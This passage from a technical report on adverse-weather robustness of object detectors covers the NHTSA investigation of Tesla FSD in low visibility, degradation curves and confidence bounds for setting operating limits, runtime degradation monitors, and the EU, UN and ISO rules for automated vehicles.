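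The FSD investigation covers sun glare and airborne dust as well as fog, and each reduces visibility differently, so the nine crashes are not all fog crashes. They also don't measure how much FSD's detection deteriorates. The alleged defect is that the software fails to detect its own deterioration, and a system can lose a lot of detection range in fog without crashing if it warns the driver early enough.

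On 2 July 2026, NHTSA asked Tesla for the greatest distance at which FSD can detect and classify objects in clear, well-lit conditions and in fog, smoke and glare, with the fog density where known (*Information Request ID EA26002-01*, 2026). A full answer would give a degradation curve with a clean baseline for software already in use. NHTSA also asked how often the visibility monitor raises correct alarms, raises false alarms and fails to raise an alarm when it should. Tesla has to explain whether reducing false braking made the monitor miss more real cases, and why it changed one warning from red to yellow and removed the chime in 2024.

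Tesla's answer was due on 12 August 2026. As of early December, NHTSA had apparently neither ordered a recall nor closed the case.

### What crash counts leave out

Calculating a crash rate from the nine crashes requires knowing how many miles people drove with FSD in poor visibility. The rate would be 0.9 crashes per million miles if they drove 10 million miles in such conditions, but 0.09 if they drove 100 million. The number of vehicles cannot replace mileage, because some owners rarely use FSD and others live where fog is rare. Even with the mileage known, chance would leave a wide range of possible rates, since a count of nine is consistent with a long-run average of about 4 to 17 crashes.

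In the July letter, investigators ask Tesla for monthly mileage by driving mode and vehicle model, but not by weather. The requested mileage starts in July 2024, after the fatal crash of November 2023. Investigators could therefore use Tesla's answer to calculate a crash rate for FSD overall, but not one for fog. To measure the loss from fog, they would need both the rate in fog and the rate in clear conditions on similar roads. Human drivers crash more in fog too, so a comparison with them should use the same conditions.

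The count of nine is probably too low. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying all relevant crashes consistently, and the agency believes this could have led to under-reporting. NHTSA lists no owner complaints for the case. Information about the known crashes came from Tesla, media reports and the reports that carmakers must file under a federal order. Reports can also arrive late. Tesla filed its report on the fatal crash of 28 November 2023 seven months after the crash.

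Under-reporting matters most when it differs between conditions. If investigators miss half of all crashes in clear air and half in fog, the ratio of the two rates is still correct. But an investigator may have to watch the video to learn there was glare or dust, so low-visibility crashes may be easier to overlook. Serious crashes are also more likely to be reported than minor ones, which can make the typical crash look worse than it is.

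Outsiders have even less information. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, report three further deaths in US filings and note that redactions limit what the public can learn from them. These crashes are evidence about fog only if the records also describe the visibility.

The choice of when to drive creates a further bias. An operator of driverless taxis may suspend service in thick fog, and a Tesla driver may switch FSD off. Suppose a system would crash twice per million miles in light fog and ten times in dense fog, and half of all foggy miles are dense. Its average across all fog would be six crashes per million miles. If the operator stops the cars whenever the fog is dense, the recorded rate is only two. That rate is accurate for the service as the operator runs it, but it understates the danger of running it in all fog.

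Comparing the share of crashes that happen in fog does not avoid this problem. If 1% of a taxi service's crashes and 3% of human drivers' crashes happen in fog, the service may handle fog well, or it may stay off the road when it is foggy. Drivers who trust a system too much cause the opposite bias. In its letter, NHTSA quotes a post in which Tesla claims that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions" and asks whether that is accurate. Owners who believe the claim may use FSD in fog that more cautious drivers would avoid, so its crash record would cover harder conditions than those drivers' records.

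Switching off the software just before a crash can also hide its part in it. If FSD misses a stopped car in fog and the driver takes control two seconds before impact, a record based on who was driving at impact would attribute the crash to the driver. The July letter therefore counts any crash in which FSD was engaged at any point in the preceding 15 seconds. This includes crashes after late takeovers, but also some in which the driver had enough time to respond.

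## From a degradation curve to a deployment decision

Before a system goes into use, someone has to decide how thick fog must be for a car to slow down or an airport to stop relying on its drone cameras. The conditions in which a system is designed and permitted to work are its operational design domain (ODD). A degradation curve helps set the limits of that domain, but only after someone has decided how much performance the job requires.

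### Reading the curve

The table describes the two drone detectors that Levy Birkental and colleagues tested in simulated fog, using an illustrative minimum mAP of 0.40.

| | Clear-trained | Fog-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Start (clear air) | 0.567 | 0.515 |
| Steepest fall per 0.01 of β | 0.095, from β = 0.05 to 0.06 | 0.078, from β = 0.12 to 0.13 |
| Thickest tested fog that meets the minimum | none | β = 0.09 (0.408) |
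| Start of the flat tail | about β = 0.10 | not reached |

If the starting score is below the minimum, no fog limit will make the detector meet it. Errors in estimating the fog matter most on the steep part of the curve. If β is underestimated by 0.01 there, the clear-trained detector's mAP will be almost 0.1 lower than expected. In the tail, the same error makes a difference of less than 0.02, but only because the mAP is already low.

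The clear-trained detector already fails in the lightest fog tested, β = 0.05, where its mAP is 0.373. Its mAP falls below 0.40 somewhere between clear air and that level, a range the experiment did not test, so its operating limit is clear air until someone tests thinner fog. The fog-trained detector passes at β = 0.09 and fails at 0.10, where its mAP is 0.365.

Testing only in clear air and the thickest fog would put these limits in the wrong places. The next table compares the crossing point on a straight line between those two scores with the crossing point on the full curve.

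| Detector and minimum mAP | β at crossing, two conditions | β at crossing, all levels |
|---|---|---|
| Clear-trained, 0.40 | 0.043 | below 0.05 |
| Fog-trained, 0.40 | 0.038 | 0.092 |
| Clear-trained, 0.20 | 0.094 | 0.069 |
| Fog-trained, 0.20 | 0.105 | 0.126 |

At a minimum mAP of 0.40, the two-condition test ranks the detectors in the wrong order, because it gives the fog-trained one the lower fog limit. At 0.20, it would allow the clear-trained detector to operate at β = 0.09, where its measured mAP is only 0.088. The error depends on the shape of the curve. A straight line sets the limit too low for a detector whose mAP stays high before dropping sharply, and too high for one whose mAP drops sharply in light fog.

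### Average performance or a guaranteed minimum

Suppose an airport wants the detector with the higher average mAP over a year, and fog, when it occurs, is spread evenly over the ten tested levels. The clear-trained detector averages 0.125 over those levels and the fog-trained one 0.347. In clear air, the clear-trained detector leads by 0.052. If f is the share of operating time with fog, the two are equal when

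0.052 × (1 − f) = (0.347 − 0.125) × f

which gives f = 0.052/0.274, or about 19%. The fog-trained detector has the higher average only if fog fills more of the year than that.

The break-even share depends on the even spread of fog levels, which is assumed for convenience. The share would be 30% if all the fog were at the lightest level, 14% if it were all at β = 0.09, where fog training helps most, and 42% if it were all at the thickest level, where both detectors do badly.

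Averaging scores across weather conditions can also be the wrong way to choose a detector. With fog 10% of the time, the clear-trained detector has the higher average (0.523 against 0.498), although it falls below the minimum at every fog level. Better detection on clear days doesn't make up for missing a drone in fog. Weather records are also a poor estimate of how often drones will come in fog if the pilot can choose a foggy day.

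A safety rule would instead allow a detector to operate only where it meets the minimum. If fog is again present 10% of the time, the clear-trained detector could run 90% of the time. The fog-trained one could also run in five of the ten fog levels, or 95% of the time, and it could run more often than the clear-trained one however rare fog was.

The minimum has to apply only up to a stated fog thickness, because neither detector would meet it in the thickest fog. How often fog occurs still matters for deciding what to do about the remaining 5%. An airport with two foggy days a year might accept the gap, while one with fifty might pay for radar.

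Running both detectors and switching between them would avoid the loss in clear air, but it would require a reliable way to tell when fog is present.

### From average precision to stopping distance

Average precision takes all confidence thresholds into account, but a deployed detector runs at one. The fog-trained drone detector passes the 0.40 minimum at β = 0.09 with a recall of 0.760, while the clear-trained one fails at β = 0.05 with a similar recall of 0.745. Their mAP@50 is also almost equal (0.829 and 0.819), so most of the gap between pass and fail comes from how tightly the boxes fit, which may not matter to an operator who only needs a warning.

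Changing the measure can also change which detector qualifies. If the requirement were a recall of at least 0.90, the clear-trained detector would pass in clear air with 0.919, but the fog-trained one would narrowly fail even there, with 0.896.

False alarms cause their own disruption. Levy Birkental and colleagues recall that drone sightings closed London's Gatwick Airport for 36 hours and led to more than 1,000 cancelled flights. Fog training lowered precision in clear air from 0.971 to 0.946, so the share of predicted boxes that were false nearly doubled, from 2.9% to 5.4%, an increase that the 9% fall in mAP doesn't show.

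A single average also doesn't show which objects the detector misses. The fog-trained detector meets the 0.40 minimum up to β = 0.11 for large drones, 0.07 for medium ones and 0.05 for small ones. An airport that needs early warning must detect drones while they are far away and look small, so the overall limit of 0.09 would be too high.

In driving, missing a pedestrian just ahead is far worse than missing a parked car 150 m away, but average precision does not account for distance. A better criterion is recall at the required stopping distance, which is the share of pedestrians that the system detects, at the confidence threshold it actually uses, early enough for the car to stop.

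Suppose tests show that a detector reaches the required recall whenever at least 20% of the clear-air contrast remains. Under the contrast formula for uniform fog, visibility must then be at least 1.86 times the stopping distance. The table assumes a reaction time of one second.

| Speed | Stopping distance, dry road (7 m/s²) | Minimum visibility | Stopping distance, wet road (5 m/s²) | Minimum visibility |
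|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 13 m | 25 m | 15 m | 28 m |
| 50 km/h | 28 m | 52 m | 33 m | 62 m |
| 70 km/h | 46 m | 86 m | 57 m | 107 m |
| 100 km/h | 83 m | 154 m | 105 m | 195 m |

The operating limit becomes a rule that links speed to visibility, so the car can slow down in fog before it has to stop driving. The 20% figure is unlikely to hold at every distance, since a pedestrian 83 m away covers about a ninth as many pixels as one at 28 m. Engineers would therefore need to measure the required contrast separately at each stopping distance.

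### Limits from lower bounds

A score just above the minimum may be there by luck. The fog-trained detector's 0.408 at β = 0.09 is the mean of three training runs, with a standard deviation of 0.0056. For three runs, the lower 95% confidence bound on the mean is

0.408 − 2.92 × 0.0056/√3 = 0.399

which is just below the minimum. At β = 0.08, the bound is 0.429. An engineer who requires the lower bound to pass would therefore set the limit at 0.08. Even this bound leaves out the uncertainty from the choice of test videos.

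The same approach works for recall at the stopping distance. If a car detects 196 of 200 pedestrians in time, its measured recall is 98%, but the lower 95% confidence bound is about 95.5%. Showing a recall of at least 99% at that confidence level takes 299 encounters without a miss, and showing 99.9% takes 2,995. These have to be separate encounters, not frames of the same pedestrian.

Pettersen and Zhu (2026), in *Robustness of Object Detection of Autonomous Vehicles in Adverse Weather Conditions*, looked directly for the conditions in which detectors stop being safe to use. They applied seven simulated weather and lighting effects to 100 clear images, 60 from dashcams and 40 from the COCO dataset, increasing each effect in steps of 2.5% of its full strength. For each image, they recorded the first strength at which the detector's output no longer matched its output on the clear image. The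 mean over all images is the average first failure coefficient.

| Detector | Average first failure in fog | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 70.0% | 18.4 points |
| YOLOv11s | 61.1% | 27.5 points |
| YOLOv5s | 59.0% | 26.1 points |
| Detectron2 | 54.2% | 25.1 points |

Increasing the fog in small steps avoids the problem of a test with only two conditions. Pettersen and Zhu conclude that relying on Faster R-CNN can be considered dangerous above 70% fog. But the average failure point is a poor safety limit, because the detector has already failed on roughly half of the images by then. If the failure points follow a normal distribution, Faster R-CNN has failed on 5% of the images by about 40% fog, and YOLOv11s by about 16% fog. Pettersen and Zhu suggest that a safe threshold may need to account for the standard deviation.

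An engineer can also set a limit directly from the failure points, without assuming a distribution. If at most one of 100 independent images has failed by a given strength, the engineer can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of similar images fail at that strength.

The method has other weaknesses as a basis for operating limits. It compares each answer with the detector's own answer on the clear image, so a detector that misses a pedestrian in both clear air and fog counts as unaffected. It also considers only the best-recognised object in each image, so the detector could lose a pedestrian without this counting as a failure if it still recognised a large car. The percentages are settings in an image-editing program, so "70% fog" can't be matched to a weather report.

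A detector's first failure separates the conditions where it works from those where it fails only if it keeps failing as the weather gets worse. Pettersen and Zhu say it is unclear whether detectors behave this way. In their simulated snow, all four detectors lost confidence sharply between 0% and 2.5% and then partly recovered. They attribute such sudden drops to the simulation because the drops affected every detector at once.

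Limits also have to be measured again after retraining. In a second experiment, Pettersen and Zhu tested detectors that find cones for an autonomous racing car. Training on simulated bad weather raised the average score over the seven effects from 83.9% to 89.6%, but in snow the best retrained detector scored 69.7%, lower than the original's 72.4%.

### Margins for real and combined conditions

A confidence bound doesn't cover the gap between simulated and real fog, so the visibility limit needs a separate margin. An engineer can estimate that margin by repeating a few test points in a fog chamber. If a detector needs 100 m of visibility in simulation but 130 m in the chamber, the engineer could multiply the other simulated limits by 1.3. This assumes the ratio is the same at other speeds and distances, which a few more chamber tests could check.

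The limit also needs a margin for error in the car's own visibility estimate. If that estimate can be up to 20% too high, a reading of 180 m could mean a true visibility of 150 m, so a car that needs 150 m should require a reading of at least 180 m. The fog-trained drone detector has almost no room for such an error at β = 0.09. It scores 0.008 above the minimum there, and fog about 2% thicker would lower its score to the minimum.

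The right limit for one condition can also depend on another, so a single limit may be stricter than necessary in some cases and unsafe in others. In the earlier example, a car in clear air detects 90% of pedestrians with a roadside message and 50% without it. In fog, it detects 80% with the message and 20% without it. If the minimum recall is 70%, the link can lose up to half of its messages in clear air but only a sixth in fog. On a Rayleigh channel, the mean SNR therefore has to be at least 1.6 dB above the decoding threshold in clear air and 7.4 dB above it in fog.

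Testing every combination quickly becomes a lot of work, since five levels each of fog, occlusion and SNR make 125 conditions. Tests near the proposed limits are the most useful, because combined failures are most likely there. The combinations should also include lighting. The drone test set pools day and night videos, and Levy Birkental and colleagues note that their grey simulated fog suits daylight better. The limit of β = 0.09 may therefore be wrong for day, night or both.

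### Estimating severity while the system runs

An operating limit is useful only if the system can detect when that limit has been reached. A detector's confidence scores can fail to show this in thick fog, because the detector may return no boxes at all, which is also its correct output for an empty road.

*Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* describes a monitor that assesses the image instead of the detections. A small added network learns to map images with the same kind and amount of degradation close together, regardless of their content. The monitor measures how far a new image lies from the average clean image in this mapping and raises an alarm if the distance exceeds a fixed threshold. Engineers set the threshold on clean images to give an acceptable rate of false alarms.

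The monitor's score is the chance that it rates a degraded image as more degraded than a clean one, so guessing would give 50%. On COCO photographs with mixed corruptions, the best version of the monitor scored 88.6% at the lowest severity and 97.1% at the highest. Using another detector's confidence scores instead gave 52.9% and 77.7%.

Real weather was harder for the monitor. It scored 77.4% in dense fog from the Seeing Through Fog dataset, or 81.5% after training with simulated weather. With the same training, it scored 97.3% on a newer dataset, DSERT-RoLL. Neither comparison uses matched scenes.

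If the monitor's ratings of clear and foggy images follow two normal distributions with the same spread, and engineers accept false alarms on 5% of clear images, a monitor that scores 81.5% would catch only about 35% of foggy images. One that scores 97.3% would catch about 86%. At ten frames a second, a 5% false alarm rate would still mean a false alarm every two seconds on average in clear conditions, so a practical monitor has to combine many frames. This reduces random errors, but a monitor that misclassifies a particular kind of fog will probably do so in every frame.

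The monitor also doesn't predict whether the detector will fail. The detector may easily find a nearby truck in an image that the monitor rates as badly degraded, and it can miss a pedestrian in a perfect image. To set the alarm threshold from an operating limit, engineers would have to compare the monitor's ratings with recall at the stopping distance. A new camera may require recalibration. NHTSA is investigating Tesla over an alleged failure to give this kind of warning.

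Monitoring a radio link is easier in one respect, because the receiver can measure the SNR directly. But if a roadside unit sends a message only when it detects someone, silence may mean an empty crosswalk or a dead link. Regular messages that report "nobody detected" remove the ambiguity. If one is due every 100 milliseconds, the receiver can detect a gap after three consecutive misses, or about 0.3 seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels about 4 m.

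Lee and colleagues recommend measuring how a system responds to a disruption as well as how much performance it loses. Their measures include the worst performance during the disruption, the time until the system detects the problem and begins to respond, the time to recover, and any loss that remains afterwards. A car travels farther with less information during the delay before it responds, so the speed limit for driving without the link should account for that delay.

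### What rules and standards require

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (European Commission, 2022), since amended, sets the EU's rules for approving fully automated vehicles. Under the 2022 text, the manufacturer sets the boundaries of the ODD, and the vehicle must recognise them. The conditions it must recognise include rain, snow, light intensity, and fog or mist. The vehicle must also anticipate leaving the ODD and stop safely when it reaches the boundary.

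Anticipation matters because, under the regulation, the vehicle should aim to brake no harder than 4 m/s² during this manoeuvre. Stopping from 100 km/h at that rate takes about 96 m. A car that starts braking only once the fog is too thick would cover that distance outside its permitted conditions.

The regulation's performance requirements don't set a minimum detection rate or a visibility below which a vehicle must stop. The manufacturer defines its own acceptance criteria, taking into account accident data, the performance of careful human drivers and the state of the technology. It must also report the uncertainty of its test results. The regulation lists connectivity problems among the critical scenarios that the vehicle must handle, but sets no limit on message loss or delay.

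In June 2026, a UN vehicle forum approved the first global rules for fully automated driving (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). According to the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the draft required manufacturers to describe the operational design domain (ODD), including weather and lighting, but set no quantitative performance requirements. Manufacturers have to present a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the remaining risk is acceptable. According to session reports collected in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests.

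The forum prepared two texts because countries approve vehicles in different ways. One is a global technical regulation, which each country has to put into its own law. The other, UN Regulation No. 185, is for countries that approve vehicles before sale. It was not yet in force in early December 2026. A United Nations (2026) notice dated 30 July gives governments six months to object. The regulation takes effect at the end of that period, in late January 2027, unless more than a fifth of them object.

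Neither UN text settles how to treat a degraded radio link. GlobalAutoRegs lists connectivity among the subjects the original versions do not address, along with remote assistance and a common vocabulary for describing the ODD. China published a mandatory standard, GB 44721:2026, on the same day as the UN notice. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the Chinese standard applies to new vehicle types from July 2027 and to all types a year later.

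Two voluntary standards fill some of the gaps. ISO 21448 (2022) covers hazards that arise without a fault, such as when a working camera misses a pedestrian in fog. Developers who follow it look for the conditions that trigger such failures and set criteria for acceptable risk. ISO 34503 (2023) provides a vocabulary for the operational design domain that covers weather, airborne particles, lighting and connectivity. Both standards help a manufacturer state and justify a limit, but neither sets a minimum recall for pedestrians in fog.

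The EU AI Act (2024) requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness, and their instructions must state the accuracy and how it was measured. But for cars that need type approval, the Act mostly leaves such requirements to vehicle law. A car manufacturer therefore has to choose its own minimum performance and defend it to the approval authority.

### What a robustness report should contain

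An authority, or a customer, can check an operating limit only if the manufacturer or test laboratory reports enough of the evidence behind it. At a minimum, this includes:

- The software version, the sensors and the confidence threshold, all as they will be in use.
- The clean score and the score at every severity level on the same scenes, with misses and false alarms given separately.
- Severity in units that others can measure: visibility in metres and the contrast threshold behind it, the hidden share of an object and how it was determined, and the mean SNR with the length of outages.
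- Enough severity levels around the proposed limit to show where performance crosses the minimum.
- Recall for each important type of object at the stopping distance for each permitted speed, or at the warning distance for a system that doesn't drive.
- For systems that use a radio link, the scores with a perfect link and with no link.
- The number of independent scenes and training runs, with lower confidence bounds.
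- The combinations of conditions tested, including those that failed.
- Results from real fog and real radio links, and how far they differ from the simulated ones.
- The monitor's missed and false alarm rates at its actual threshold, the delay before the system responds, and what the system then does.
- The required minimum, the reason for choosing it, and the margin between the measured failure point and the operating limit.
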